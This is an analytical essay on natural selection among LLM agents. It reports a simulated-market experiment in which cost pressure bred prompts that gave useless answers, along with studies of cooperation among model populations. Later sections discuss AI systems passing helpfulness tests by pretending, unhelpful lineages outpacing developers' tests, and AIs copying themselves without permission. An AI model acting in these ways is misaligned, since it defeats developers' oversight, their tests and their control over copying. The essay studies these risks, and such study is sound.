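*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents did inherit traits and undergo selection. Each run had 20 agents that all used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

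Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, they lost 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a small piece of text) they produced. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, the program picked a parent from the five most profitable survivors and had the model rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". In a third condition, the program removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents at random too.

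The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition. Its last column shows how many of the original prompts still had descendants in the final round.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens used, first to last round | Surviving founders, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fines for wrong answers** | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| **Charge per token** | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
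| **No selection** | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that used 309 tokens a round would go bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that used 160 would last until the seventeenth. Selection therefore favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator". But a model that doesn't write down its working gets most long multiplications wrong, so accuracy collapsed even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. Without selection, accuracy rose, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. If it reflects a bias in how the model rewrites prompts, selection in this market had to overcome that bias.

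No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have been pursuing its own interest. Pilgrim and colleagues observe that the result still resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks described, since the agents saved resources and gave useless answers. It also fits Boudry and Friederich's warning that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. The experimenters wrote the rules and controlled all reproduction, yet they bred a trait no customer would want. A customer who checked the answers could have prevented this. The agents never interacted, so the experiment can't show whether they would have helped or exploited each other.

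Other experiments do let agents interact. Pilgrim and colleagues report that Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had language models play a game of repeated donations for ten generations. The top half of each generation survived and advised newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o and didn't rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no condition without selection, so some of the change may have come from how models rewrite advice.

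*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had language models write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds, then examined which mixtures a population reaches under selection, as better strategies spread. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven tournaments against classic strategies, and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. With a 10% chance, a match lasts ten rounds on average. With a 75% chance, it lasts only about 1.3, which is close to the one-shot game. One tournament added a random player in every phase to keep the population from settling.

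*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulated a hunter-gatherer society with language models as the agents, and selfish agents did badly. Over 20 runs, agents with universal or reciprocal morality survived most consistently, though the most successful type changed when moral judgement became more demanding. The agents in this simulation could perceive and remember what others did, whereas selfish agents in the running model prevail because nobody can tell which agents are selfish. The two results therefore don't conflict.

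A population of models can also behave altruistically without selection. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, had more than 200 agents choose where to live in a simulated city in which personal and collective benefit conflicted. They concluded that models differ in an "intrinsic social action logic" as well as in reasoning ability. Selection could act on such differences, but the study doesn't show which kind of model would leave more copies.

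### Training is not reproduction

One objection to all such arguments is that developers train most models by gradient descent, which isn't natural selection. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates which small change to the numbers in a network would reduce its error fastest, then makes that change, so the changes aren't random like mutations. It also works on one network rather than a population, so the network has no rivals to outbreed.

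The objection holds within a training run. Selfishness spreads in the evolutionary model because it leaves more offspring, but a wish to multiply wouldn't reduce a network's error in predicting text. Training can still produce unwanted preferences, but we can't predict them from a theory of reproduction. Reinforcement learning is more like natural selection, and if it rewards each run of a model separately, it may favour a wish for reward in "this run", which is an indexical preference.

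Selection can also act on finished models. Developers keep some and discard others, and users copy the prompts that work. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that every new model adds to the variation that selection needs. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, the population evolved without training or any other change to the network's weights. So how a developer made the first model doesn't determine what competition will do to its successors.

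### What software changes about the decay of altruism

In biology, groups of altruists decay partly because copying errors produce selfish mutants. A computer can compare a copied file with the original and discard the copy if a single bit differs, so a group of identical altruists need not produce any such mutants. But identical networks can behave very differently under different instructions, as the silent calculators did, so exact copying protects altruism only if the operator also controls the instructions.

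Recognition is also easier for software. An AI that helps only programs whose files match its own could easily pass the two-thirds threshold for resisting impostors, provided it can confirm that the other agent is running the file it shows. But after every update, the AI and its former copies would stop helping each other. An AI that judged other programs by their likely behaviour wouldn't have this problem, but networks are so opaque that it might often misjudge them.

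One type of program can gain ground in a mixed population even when the programs can read each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) divided agents built on the model Kimi-K2 equally among three types and let them play games in which each could see the other's program. The study then used the agents' payoffs to calculate which types would become more common. In one of the games, a single type gained ground from most starting mixtures. Inheritance was only part of the calculation, since no agent actually produced another.

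Groups of AIs can form and dissolve much faster than groups of animals. An operator can end a group after each task and start the next one from a single copy, so altruists are grouped only with other altruists. However, operators may have reasons to mix different AIs in a group, and in the running model altruism declines if a group has even two founders chosen at random.

Designers can also vary software on purpose. They can remove a selfish trait from every copy in one update, while natural selection would need many generations, but they can spread one just as quickly. Boudry and Friederich note that developers borrow heavily from one another's systems, so a trait can spread beyond the lineage where it began. If every developer adopted the same prompt because it cut costs, and that prompt also produced a selfish trait, the trait could reach all their systems in one generation. Deliberate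 variation therefore favours altruism only if the people who choose the variants want altruistic systems.

### From helping copies to helping people

Exact copying, reliable recognition and fast regrouping can all keep AIs helping their own kind, because the recipient carries the same inherited rule as the giver. A person doesn't carry that rule, so an AI that gives up 0.2 copies to help a person leaves fewer copies than one that doesn't help, unless people give it something in return. Loyalty among AIs may even make things worse for people, because a group whose members never cheat one another is a stronger competitor.

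People can reward a model's help with extra copies as long as they control copying. Suppose developers make 0.3 extra copies of each helpful model, and a model gains 0.2 copies by serving itself or its kind instead of helping. If developers use tests to withhold a share q of the extra copies from unhelpful models, helpfulness spreads when 0.3q exceeds 0.2, so q must again exceed two thirds. Here the developers do the checking, and an impostor is a model that passes the tests without being helpful.

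Hendrycks and others worry that an AI that understands the test will pass it by pretending. Boudry and Friederich answer that the argument is circular, because an AI would already need to be selfish to have that motive. But an AI needn't be selfish to have it, since one that wanted only paperclips would also have reason to avoid being discarded. Their stronger objection is that a Darwinian explanation requires unhelpfulness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and responding.

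In the model, how long developers have to improve a test depends partly on how well it already works. If tests withhold 60% of the extra copies, unhelpful AI systems leave 1.32 copies each and helpful ones leave 1.3. Starting from one system in a thousand, the unhelpful ones need about 450 generations to make up half the population. If the tests catch none of them, they need 48. Developers would therefore have centuries to improve a test that works 60% of the time if a new generation came every year, but less than three weeks if one came every hour.

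If AIs could copy themselves without permission, people couldn't withhold extra copies, and no test would protect helpful models. Boudry and Friederich agree that this would be dangerous, but they doubt that intelligent machines would leave their own evolution to blind selection. An AI that valued human welfare could decide to make only copies that shared this value, and Demski and colleagues' theorems suggest conditions under which it wouldn't want to change its mind. Its lineage might still have to compete, and if its members spent their effort on people and got nothing back, rivals that kept their effort for themselves would outgrow it.
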